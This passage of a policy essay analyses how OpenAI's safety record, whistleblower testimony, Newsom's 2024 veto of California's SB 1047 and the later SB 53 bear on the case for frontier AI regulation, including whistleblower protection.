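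Beri and Baker acknowledge that they studied only famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. Their sample cannot show how many reports are mistaken or petty, the concern Anthropic raised when it warned of "spurious" complaints.

### Objections and replies

Opponents of the bill mostly did not address the insiders' testimony. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, Goldman (2024) quoted several of them in July, six weeks after the Right to Warn letter. Andrew Ng, who founded the AI research group Google Brain, wanted rules on harmful uses such as deepfake pornography. Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI start-up, objected to a small unelected board enforcing vague standards. In Lovely's August article, Yann LeCun of Meta predicted that start-ups would fail without open models, and Lofgren thought the science of AI safety was still at an early stage. In both articles, none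 of them discussed what OpenAI's former staff had said.

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, came closest to attacking the people making the case for the bill. He dismissed a list of organisations behind it as "EA just doing EA things", meaning effective altruism. Fortune (2024) reported a similar complaint from critics who feared that people focused on existential risk would produce laws that stifle innovation. These complaints are about motives and have no bearing on the documents about the exit agreements.

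When Business Insider asked OpenAI about the former employees' August letter, a company spokesperson referred to Kwon's letter. Kwon had written his letter a day before theirs, so he could not have been responding to their account of the incidents.

Opponents could have made better objections. One is that Saunders and Kokotajlo were only two people, and people who resign in protest are unlikely to be typical of those who stay. This does not matter for much of the record, since Altman confirmed the equity clause himself, and whether a safety approval was missed does not depend on how content other employees were. But it matters a lot for claims about culture and priorities, which can't be judged fairly without evidence from people who stayed and were free to talk.

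Critics could also point out that none of the incidents led to a catastrophe. The two men anticipated this, writing that it was "only because truly dangerous systems have not yet been built". Airlines and hospitals investigate near misses for the same reason. But this reply assumes OpenAI would be as careless with a dangerous model as with a rude chatbot. It might be more careful, since it published its Preparedness Framework only in late 2023, after the India test and Bing, and the framework allowed its board to overrule senior management. The best answer is that the framework was another promise, and outsiders could not check whether the company was keeping it.

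A related objection is that most of the incidents fell outside the bill's subject. A chatbot telling a journalist to leave his wife is not comparable to mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and an unfair exit agreement is not in itself a safety failure. The objection is right that the incidents provide almost no evidence about how dangerous future models will be, though they are evidence of whether a company follows its own procedures and lets people complain. The two men relied on other evidence for the danger, including a paper in *Science* by twenty-five scientists on extreme risks from AI. If that evidence is wrong, OpenAI's conduct is not enough to justify SB 1047.

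Laws normally apply to a whole industry. Imposing new duties on Google or Anthropic because of OpenAI's conduct may be unfair to them, but a statute aimed at one company would be unfair in a different way. Other companies also did poorly in the White House study. OpenAI came first, the average score was only 53%, and 11 of the 16 companies got no points for protecting model weights. These scores measure what companies disclosed, so they support a disclosure duty for all companies, but they cannot show that other companies silenced their staff.

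Companies in the same industry also share a reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after a major industry crisis than before it, and that this harm shrank once the industry had set up a self-regulatory body. A careful AI company might therefore want rules that bind its careless rivals. But together with King and Lenox's results on pollution, the finding also suggests that a voluntary scheme can protect an industry's reputation without improving what its members do.

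The exit agreements seem to weaken the case for legislation. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms within weeks of Vox's story, without a new law, a fine or a court order. On this view, a free press is enough to correct such conduct.

Publicity did work, but only after Kokotajlo had risked his equity and someone had given a reporter the documents. A system that depends on people doing this will miss many problems. OpenAI also gave up little by making the change, as it said it had never taken anyone's equity. A company would give up much more by delaying a major product because of a worrying test, and bad press might not be enough to make it do so.

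Ruvinsky, summarising Short and Toffel's work for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, reported that monitoring by regulators does more than their threats to make companies keep promises to police themselves. Activists can provide some of that monitoring too. If so, the objection is a reason for lighter penalties, but it strengthens the case for disclosure and whistleblower protection, because reporters and activists need information about a company to monitor it.

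The strongest objection to the case for SB 1047 is that OpenAI's record might justify only part of the bill. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the policy writer Dean Ball suggested after the veto that supporters split the bill and consider audits, whistleblower protection and transparency separately. California later did this in part with SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency.

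A supporter of the whole bill could reply that a duty without a penalty is just another promise, which is roughly what King and Lenox found in the chemical industry. This is a good reason to penalize breaches of the duties of disclosure and honesty, but liability for disasters and a ban on release need a separate justification.

### How much support each duty gets

The table grades the bill's main duties by how well OpenAI's record supports them. There may still be good arguments, unrelated to OpenAI, for a duty with a low grade.

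| Duty | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Let workers report to state officials without retaliation | Strong | OpenAI made departing staff choose between silence and their vested equity |
| Run an anonymous internal channel that reaches directors | Strong | OpenAI's directors reportedly got incomplete or wrong information about GPT-4 approvals |
| Follow the safety protocol as written | Fairly strong | The India test, if Kokotajlo was right about the missing approval |
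| Publish the protocol | Moderate | Outsiders need a text to check, but OpenAI already had a public plan |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Moderate | Former staff pointed to a newspaper report of the security breach; it may not have been serious enough to count |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Moderate | Nobody outside could check compliance, but evidence that audits work is mixed |
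| Secure models against theft | Weak to moderate | The breach raises doubts, but the two men did not allege that anyone stole a model |
| Test for critical harm and keep records | Weak | None of the incidents was a failure to test for weapons or cyberattacks |
| Withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Weak | No incident involved a model that could cause critical harm |
| Build a shutdown capability | None | No incident involved a model that OpenAI could not switch off |
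| Make cloud companies identify large customers | None | The incidents had nothing to do with cloud customers |

The case for whistleblower protection is strong partly because it doesn't depend on believing that OpenAI was reckless or that catastrophe is close. If the company's safety work was good, workers would have had little to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds a reason specific to the industry: private companies build most frontier AI models, and American law generally protects whistleblowers better in the public sector than in the private one.

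Audits are harder to assess. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate companies and impose sanctions, and an annual auditor seems to fit that description. But Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, which used records from 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest benefit could be hard to detect. Under SB 1047, a state official would also have had access to the auditors' full reports and the power to sue. That makes the chemical result less discouraging, but the result is hardly an argument for audits.

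The Bing launch is the incident most relevant to the release ban, because Microsoft reportedly went ahead despite OpenAI's warning. Anyone who distrusts OpenAI's smaller promises also has reason to distrust its Seoul promise to hold back a model it could not make safe, because keeping that promise could cost OpenAI far more.

But SB 1047 would have done more than hold OpenAI to that promise. The state could have asked a court to decide that a risk was unreasonable even when the company thought it was acceptable. To justify this, supporters need to show that courts and state lawyers would judge such risks well enough to do more good than harm, and OpenAI's failings are not evidence of that. A ban on unreasonable risks would also be hard to enforce without help from inside the company. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a stricter system in which developers would need a regulator's approval,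 recommends whistleblower protections and rewards as a large step towards making enforcement feasible. But whistleblower protections would be useful even without a ban.

The bill's penalties fit Saunders and Kokotajlo's argument poorly. The two complained about a company that could break its own rules without consequences when nobody was hurt. But because of the limits placed on fines in August, none of the incidents in their letter would clearly have led to a fine, even if the bill had covered the models involved. Their argument better supports a modest fine for breaking a published safety plan or lying about it, even if nobody has been hurt.

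## September 2024: the employees' statement, Senate testimony and the veto

Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to decide on SB 1047. In the weeks before, more than a hundred current and former AI company workers urged him to sign it, and Saunders and former OpenAI director Helen Toner testified about the company in the US Senate. Their testimony was more specific than the August letter and strengthened the case against OpenAI's safety practices. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September because of its design and did not mention OpenAI's conduct or whistleblowers.

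### The employees' statement

Only two people had signed the August letter, but around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supported the statement of 9 September, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards, and they called the bill a "meaningful step forward".

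Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike all signed the statement. So did former Google employee Geoffrey Hinton, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI.

Reports of the number of signatories vary. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives 113. Later in September, Yoshua Bengio said there were over 125 in a public appeal to Newsom, reproduced in the blog post *AI 82 The Governor Ponders*. On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, wrote "120+" in their press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Some people probably signed after publication, though rounding may explain part of the difference.

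Many of the signatories were not defying an employer. Some were former employees, Anthropic had told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, and Musk supported the bill. Signing was harder for people whose current employer wanted the bill to fail. The San Francisco Standard, in a passage that Tech.co quoted, counted 37 such signatories, about a third of the 113: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

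On rough estimates of staff numbers from the time, fewer than one in a hundred employees signed the statement at Google DeepMind (about 2,600 staff), OpenAI (more than 1,700) or Meta's AI research group (about 1,200), so it cannot show what most staff thought. But a missing signature is weak evidence of opposition, because an employee might agree with the statement and still not want to contradict the company in public. Many employees also do work unrelated to testing models for dangerous abilities, and their views on whether such tests are feasible matter less.

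Some signatories stayed anonymous, so outsiders could not check who they were or what they knew. Still, only four current OpenAI employees had signed the Right to Warn letter in June, all anonymously, and 15 signed the new statement three months later. Dissent inside the company may have grown, people may have felt safer after OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms, or the new statement may have been easier to sign.

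The September statement was milder. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) had listed incidents at OpenAI and written that the company had chosen to "fearmonger and offer excuses". In the sentences that Axios and Tech.co quoted, the signatories of the September statement accuse nobody. An OpenAI engineer could have signed it while believing that the company had behaved well, so the signatures do not show support for the claims about India, security or Aschenbrenner's dismissal.

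The statement strengthened the case for the bill by addressing how dangerous future models would be, a question that OpenAI's record barely touched. Over a hundred people with industry experience thought the danger might be close. They were also well placed to judge whether companies could carry out the tests, but they had no special knowledge of how well a state Attorney General would enforce the law or how start-up investors would react to it.

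### What Saunders told the Senate

On 17 September, Saunders and Toner testified under oath before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The other two witnesses were Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, and David Evan Harris, who had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Meta. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, were drafting a federal framework for AI with licensing, an independent oversight body and liability for harm, so the witnesses were advising on federal law, not SB 1047. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) contains the exchanges.

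The most serious new allegation was about security. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024), who had worked at OpenAI for three years, described "long periods of time" in which he or hundreds of other engineers there could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. His testimony supplied an example that he and Kokotajlo had not given in August, when they referred to security concerns beyond the breach.

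He did not allege that anyone had stolen a model, and he gave no dates, so his account is hard to compare with Altman's assurance to the Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI had strict internal controls. But a security gap that hundreds of people could exploit is serious, particularly if one of them is working for a foreign government. His account supports a legal duty to protect models from theft better than the breach mentioned in the August letter does, because outsiders could not assess that breach.

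Saunders also told the senators that OpenAI wanted to maintain "research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they slowed researchers down. He said the company promised customers a release date before deciding how much safety work to do, and that office politics influenced the decision. He added that the leaders of the Superalignment team and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Leike, his former manager, had made a similar complaint in May but had not described how the company set its deadlines.

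A few days before the hearing, OpenAI announced a new model, o1. Saunders called it the first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the testing for such abilities, but he worried that the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour and might miss something important in a later model.

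He expected that model to come soon. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of a catastrophically dangerous system within about three years, and said many people at OpenAI talked in similar terms. A senator could reject this forecast, as well as Kokotajlo's much higher estimate of the risk of disaster, and still take the account of the access controls seriously.

In making his case for a law, Saunders testified that the incentives to develop quickly "apply to the entire industry", not just to OpenAI. Harris gave an example from his career. In 2018 Facebook voluntarily cut back on viral videos. TikTok took over their audience, and Facebook and Instagram later brought back much the same videos to win users from TikTok. If AI companies compete in the same way, a careful company that delays a product may lose customers to a careless one, which is a reason for rules that bind both.

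### What Toner told the Senate

Toner sat on the board of OpenAI's governing nonprofit from 2021 until November 2023 and was one of the directors who removed Altman. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she wrote that the experience had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

Blumenthal asked what she had in mind. She still had duties of confidentiality, so she chose two incidents the press had already covered. One was the test in India. In the exchange Hendrix published, she said Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users there without approval from the Deployment Safety Board. That is more than the few thousand in The Markup's report. She also made clear that Microsoft had launched the model, which the August letter had not.

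Toner's account is the best public support for Kokotajlo's claim about the missing approval, because she was a director in 2022, when the test took place, whereas he had learned of it secondhand. But she introduced the incident as something reporters had written about, and she may have first heard of it from the same people he did. She also had an interest in showing that the board had been right to distrust Altman.

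Her other example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, the day before a Google event that the company thought might upstage it. Toner said people inside OpenAI had raised concerns that it had not been able to fully carry out its safety commitments before the launch. Her account was second-hand, because she had left the board by then, and she did not specify which commitments she meant. GPT-4o launched ten months after OpenAI signed the White House commitments, so if the concerns were justified, this is a much stronger candidate for a broken promise than either of the older incidents.

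Hawley then read her part of Altman's 2023 testimony, which said that OpenAI conducts extensive testing and brings in outside experts before it releases any new system. He asked whether this was accurate. She answered that the company's activities could accurately be described that way, but that the important questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. She added that a safety team might help design a product from the start or might get it a couple of weeks before the deadline.

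Her answer weakens the claim that OpenAI plainly lied about its testing. It also points to a problem with promises that can arise even when a company is honest, since a company can keep a promise of "extensive testing" with three months of work or with one week. The detailed written protocol in SB 1047 would have reduced companies' freedom to decide how much testing was enough.

When Hawley asked whether OpenAI's safety procedures were adequate, Toner replied that it depended on how fast the research moved. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and somewhat less concern if they were wrong. She praised the idea behind the Preparedness Framework but noted that OpenAI had reassigned the respected expert it had hired to run the Preparedness team.

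That same week, according to *AI 82 The Governor Ponders*, OpenAI also made its safety and security committee an independent committee of the board, without Altman, and gave it the authority to delay a release. This partly met the former employees' concerns, since the chief executive would no longer help review his own launches. But the company had created the committee and could presumably change it again. The post also asked whether the full board could overrule the committee.

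### The laws they asked for

Saunders and Toner proposed federal measures that overlapped a good deal with SB 1047.

| Subject | Saunders | Toner | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Protection even if the company has broken no law, and a contact in government with relevant expertise | Clear legal channels for safety concerns outside existing law | Protection for reports to two state officials, even if the company has broken no law |
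| Outside checks | Third-party testing before and after release | Audits for some systems, with a federal authority to license auditors | Annual audit of compliance |
| Disclosure | Mandatory transparency, including test results | Training data, tests, risk management, internal use and incidents | Redacted protocol; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Oversight | Independent organisation | More technical staff in government; groundwork for stricter oversight later | Existing state agency, with a board of nine |
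| Liability | No specific proposal | Clearer rules on who is responsible for harm | Civil suits by the Attorney General |

Neither of them asked in written testimony for a shutdown capability or a general ban on releasing risky models, the duties for which OpenAI's record provided the least support. Saunders came closest to asking for a ban when he told Blumenthal that companies should test for dangerous capabilities and face extra requirements only once a model had them. He wanted the government to set those requirements in advance. Otherwise, he warned, a company might spend billions of dollars on a model, finish it with safety concerns unresolved, and have no clear rule about what to do.

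Toner shared the Right to Warn signatories' complaint about practices that were worrying but legal, and concluded that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". Mitchell added that staff did not know when or how to report a problem. She suggested an agency that workers could call with a hypothetical question before risking their jobs.

SB 1047 would have met the request for protection better than the request for expertise. The bill no longer included the Frontier Model Division, so an engineer who wanted, as Saunders put it, to talk to somebody who understood the issue might not have found such a person.

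### Newsom's objections

Before the veto, in remarks that *AI 82 The Governor Ponders* quoted, Newsom worried about a "chilling effect" on California's AI industry and said he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones. Bengio replied that AI was rapidly getting better at the abilities that make hacking and biological attacks more likely, and that the public should not have to wait for a catastrophe.

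In his veto message, Newsom (2024) first questioned whether the threshold for regulation should depend on the cost and computing power that went into a model or on the risks it actually posed. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous.

He was right that the bill had this gap. A company could train a model on biological data alone for far less than $100 million, and that model might be more useful for designing a pathogen than a general chatbot. The new o1 also gave his argument some support, because SB 1047 counted only the computing power used in training, while *AI 82 The Governor Ponders* attributed o1's progress to heavy use of computing power when it answers a question. o1 was quite possibly below the bill's threshold, judging by the committee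 staff's June estimate for the most advanced models, yet Saunders thought it showed the first signs of a biological risk.

A law based on a model's actual risks would have to specify who must test models to discover them. Computing power and cost are crude measures, but a company can estimate both before it starts training. Toner had told the senators that there was no agreed scientific method for assessing a model's risks, so a threshold based on risk would have been hard to write in 2024. The law could have required every developer to test, but that would have burdened the small companies that Newsom did not want to discourage.

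Under SB 1047, size determined which companies had duties, but whether they could release a model depended on the risk it posed. This is close to what Newsom wanted regulators to consider.

Industry opponents had a more technical complaint about the threshold, which was tied to average market prices for cloud computing. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) says that an average would be hard to establish because large customers negotiate their own prices and discounts. This could have mattered for a company whose spending was close to $100 million, but not for one that had spent several times as much. Newsom did not use the argument.

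Newsom's other main objection was that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it would apply strict standards "to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.

This is a sensible way to regulate some harms. A model that screens patients or job applicants can do more damage through bias than one that suggests recipes, and the rules for each can differ. It works less well for the harms in SB 1047. A general chatbot that suggests recipes to one user may help another with a pathogen, and labeling it a cooking assistant would not make it safe. Bing was a search engine, which does not seem like a high-risk environment, so a law of the kind Newsom described might not have covered the India test either.

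Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on evidence, and wrote that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks and to the risk analyses his agencies were doing for California's critical infrastructure. He noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days.

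Newsom's request for evidence was reasonable, but the companies held much of it. SB 1047 would have given the state access to unredacted protocols, auditors' reports, incident reports and accounts from staff, which could have helped show whether the risks were real. When Newsom vetoed the whole bill for lack of evidence, he also gave up these ways of collecting it. He could reply that the state should gather evidence before it adopts duties backed by penalties, but that would be an argument for passing the disclosure and whistleblower clauses first.

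### Where Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters

Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI had wanted, but he did not accept the company's main argument against it. Kwon had argued in August that the federal government, not California, should deal with AI risks to national security. Newsom wrote that he disagreed with people who thought the state had no role in this. He thought "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

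Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. He wrote that companies had to adopt safety protocols and that the consequences for "bad actors" had to be severe, clear and enforceable. He promised to work with the legislature and outside experts on a better approach, and the same day he announced a group to advise him.

### Whistleblowers and company conduct in the veto message

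Newsom did not mention whistleblowers, OpenAI, exit agreements or the companies' voluntary commitments. He came closest to discussing conduct with the phrase "bad actors", by which he may have meant criminals who misuse a model rather than developers who neglect safety.

A supporter of Saunders and Kokotajlo could fairly complain that Newsom did not answer their argument, which the two former employees had made in a joint letter addressed to the state's leaders a month earlier. He did reply to people who saw no problem to solve and to people who thought California should stay out of national security. The veto left the public relying on the voluntary promises that the two men distrusted. Newsom's criticisms of the threshold also do little to explain why a worker who reports a dangerous model should go unprotected.

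But his silence is poor evidence of what he thought. A veto message briefly explains why a governor will not sign a bill, and it need not address every argument in the bill's favor. A California governor also cannot sign the whistleblower section of a bill like this and veto the rest. If Newsom thought the threshold was a fatal flaw, he had to reject the whole bill, even if he believed everything Saunders and Kokotajlo had written and liked its protections for workers.

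The veto therefore does not show that the former employees were wrong about OpenAI, or that Newsom privately agreed with them. What he wrote supports their conclusion more than their critics', because they were arguing against relying on voluntary promises and he wanted enforceable consequences. He objected to using a computing-power threshold to choose which models to regulate, and if that is a bad method, it is bad however OpenAI behaved.

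### The lobbying

Some of the bill's supporters thought Newsom's written reasons for the veto mattered less than the lobbying. The main example in Lovely's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* is a Fortune article by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and one of the best-known AI researchers. Li wrote that the bill's "kill switch" would effectively destroy the open-source AI community. Pelosi and the members of Congress who opposed the bill cited her prominently. Neither they nor Fortune mentioned that she had founded a billion-dollar start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned hard against the bill. Newsom then named her first among his new advisers.

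Lovely called Li's claim false, and the bill's final text supports him, since the shutdown requirement did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. Readers should also have known about her company. But a financial interest does not show that she was insincere, and many academics with no such interest also opposed the bill.

AI companies were divided over the bill. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account from the bill's supporters, lists OpenAI, Meta and Google against it and xAI for it, with Anthropic moving toward support after the amendments. This division makes it hard to believe a theory popular with some opponents, that the largest AI companies were behind the bill and wanted it to crush smaller rivals. Anthropic had cautiously approved the bill but, according to The Nation (2024), belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed it, along with Google and OpenAI.

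Harris had described this kind of lobbying to the senators twelve days before the veto. He had worked on other AI bills in California, and he said that lobbyists, sometimes for named companies and sometimes behind industry groups, would ask legislators at the last moment to replace "shall" with "may", which makes a legal duty optional. He said AI executives kept calling for regulation in public while their lobbyists tried to kill or weaken almost every bill.

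Supporters lobbied as well. The sponsors claimed that over 4,000 people had called the governor's office in September and over 7,000 had signed a petition. They also claimed that 77% of California voters backed the bill. A YouGov poll found 78% in favour and 12% against. *AI 82 The Governor Ponders*, which strongly favoured the bill, conceded that the YouGov poll's wording seemed somewhat slanted towards support and that most people knew very little about the subject.

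None of this establishes why Newsom vetoed the bill. He shared the industry's worry about innovation, but he could have come to it on his own, since California was, by his count, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

### Reactions to the veto

Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of large companies. His statement, which the sponsors published, was closer to the former employees' argument than anything Newsom wrote. He praised the large AI companies for "admirable commitments" to reduce risks, but said voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He added that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". This last claim was slightly too strong, since negligence law and the reporting duties in Biden's executive order still applied.

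He also thought Newsom's criticisms contradicted each other, because Newsom said the bill went both too far and not far enough. This is not quite fair, since a law can burden harmless uses of large models while missing dangerous small ones, and Newsom said the bill did both. Wiener had a better complaint about timing. He would have welcomed these objections from the governor's office while he could still amend the bill.

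The bill's sponsors criticized the veto more harshly. Nathan Calvin called it a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety", and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed it on the influence of a rich industry. The sponsors offered reporters interviews with three former OpenAI employees: Saunders; Cullen O'Keefe, who had led policy research; and Jeffrey Wu, who had led alignment work.

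In the same days, news broke that OpenAI, which a nonprofit board had controlled since its early years, intended to become fully for-profit. Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Sad times for AI safety* that to many people the directors who fired Altman now looked "100% vindicated" in their fear that he would move the company away from its original mission. Aaronson regretted that they had not explained their concerns clearly at the time. The nonprofit's control was one of the internal guardrails Toner had called fragile, though a change of ownership does not prove that OpenAI's models are unsafe. No law then in force in California gave OpenAI's workers the protection that SB 1047 would have added.

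Wiener said he would work with the governor's advisers in the legislature the following year.

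## 2025: whistleblower protection becomes law in SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law kept the whistleblower protection and the published safety plan, but dropped the ban on risky releases, the shutdown capability and the outside audits. It gives special protection to fewer workers than SB 1047 would have, but gives those workers more help in court. It also lets the state fine a large company for breaking its own safety plan even when nobody has been hurt. Saunders and Kokotajlo had complained about something close to this kind of breach, which SB 1047's main fines would not have covered.

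### The expert report

Newsom chose three people to lead the group he announced on the day of the veto: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June. The group recommended that lawmakers "trust but verify", drawing on what companies know about their models but giving outsiders ways to check it. It did not argue for or against any bill.

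Several people from the dispute over OpenAI reviewed the draft, including Toner, Bengio, Harris and Lessig, the Right to Warn group's lawyer. So did Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until late 2024. Saunders and Kokotajlo are not on the list of reviewers. The list shows only that the drafters heard from some of OpenAI's critics, since reviewing a draft doesn't mean endorsing it.

The group's best evidence for mandatory disclosure was the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 large developers on what they had made public. They averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for how they reduced them. The group wanted companies to publish more about their safety practices, security and pre-release testing. For outside tests, it wanted to know how long the testers had the model, who paid them, and whether they were free to say what they found. This would make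 it easier to judge claims of extensive testing, which Toner had discussed in the Senate.

The group also looked at older industries. ExxonMobil's researchers had modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative, and tobacco companies had suppressed research on their products. The group said it was not suggesting that AI companies had the same motives. Because these companies were caught, their cases show that companies can hide what they know, but not how often they do. The cases also support outside verification, since a company required to publish may still publish something false.

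On verification, the group argued that independent evaluators are more numerous and more varied than a company's own testers, and have no commercial tie to it. But many companies' terms of service forbid safety research, and researchers who find flaws risk losing their accounts or being sued. The group recommended a legal safe harbour for these researchers, which SB 53 does not contain.

The section on whistleblowers begins with the Right to Warn letter. The group noted that most whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, but that a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may break no law. It suggested that legislators consider protecting a broader range of reports. Its example closely resembles the allegation about the India test, which the section does not mention. The group took no side on whether to cover contractors, saying that this would improve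 accountability but that companies might need extra reporting channels. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, welcomed the draft's section on whistleblowers and called such protections "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions".

Surprisingly, the group deliberately left out how to enforce whistleblower protection and how it should interact with non-disclosure agreements, even though OpenAI's exit agreements had done more than anything else to make the subject urgent in California.

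Newsom had also asked for evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. The group reported that the evidence of biological and other weapons risks had grown since its March draft. In April 2025 OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google had said Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Experts still disagreed, and some thought such risks were decades away. Much of the new evidence came from documents the companies had published voluntarily, and California law at the time would have let them publish less.

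### From the first version to the signed law

Wiener began 2025 with SB 53, a much smaller bill than SB 1047. At first its two main parts were whistleblower protection and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, both of which had been in SB 1047. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. After the expert report came out, Wiener added requirements for safety plans, reports on new models and incident reporting. The bill was still officially titled "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers" in *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July.

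At that point the bill protected every employee of a large developer. It also banned contracts that would stop outside firms working on catastrophic risk, or their staff, from going to the authorities. Wiener agreed to make the bill stricter in committee, including by adding annual outside audits from 2030. The committee's staff said the delay would give the AI auditing industry time to grow.

Most of the later changes went the other way. By the time of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis for a hearing on 11 September, Wiener had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. He had:

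- removed the audits
- taken contractors out of the whistleblower protections
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue at which a company owes the full duties from $100 million to $500 million
- made companies' assessments of risks from internal use confidential, where the July text would have had them published.

He had also limited the special protection to employees with particular safety duties. One change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold in its definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

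The final law has much in common with what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, including a focus on publishing and following a plan, a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and no duties for cloud companies. Anthropic supported the bill and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates."

### OpenAI's position and the former employees' part

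OpenAI campaigned against SB 1047 as a whole in 2024, but did not do the same with SB 53. Kwon had wanted California to leave frontier safety to the federal government. By August 2025, when OpenAI wrote to Newsom, it was willing to accept a state law if it could comply by following European or federal rules it had already agreed to.

OpenAI got part of what it wanted. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's rules on reporting incidents. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent or stricter, and a company that chooses to follow it but fails to do so violates California law. The provision does not extend to the European code, and companies that use it must still publish a safety plan and comply with the whistleblower protections.

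OpenAI is not on the September analysis's lists of supporters and opponents, and Anthropic is the only large AI developer that is. TechNet, the trade group that OpenAI belonged to in 2024, opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further.

Former OpenAI employees were also less prominent than in 2024. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, registered its support. The committee's staff cited *AI 2027*, a forecast he had co-written, in a footnote on how soon AGI might arrive.

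In its findings, the legislature does make a mild version of the argument from conduct. It credits the major developers with voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, but says that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It does not accuse OpenAI or any other developer of breaking a promise. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, says the bill would create a "level playing field" by turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

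### What companies must publish

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Unlike SB 1047, it has no minimum training cost. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

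A large frontier developer must publish a plan, called a frontier AI framework, and comply with it. The plan must describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if so, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. The law does not specify what these practices must be. A company may weaken its plan, but must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

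When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers need to include little more than a description of the product. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders were involved.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

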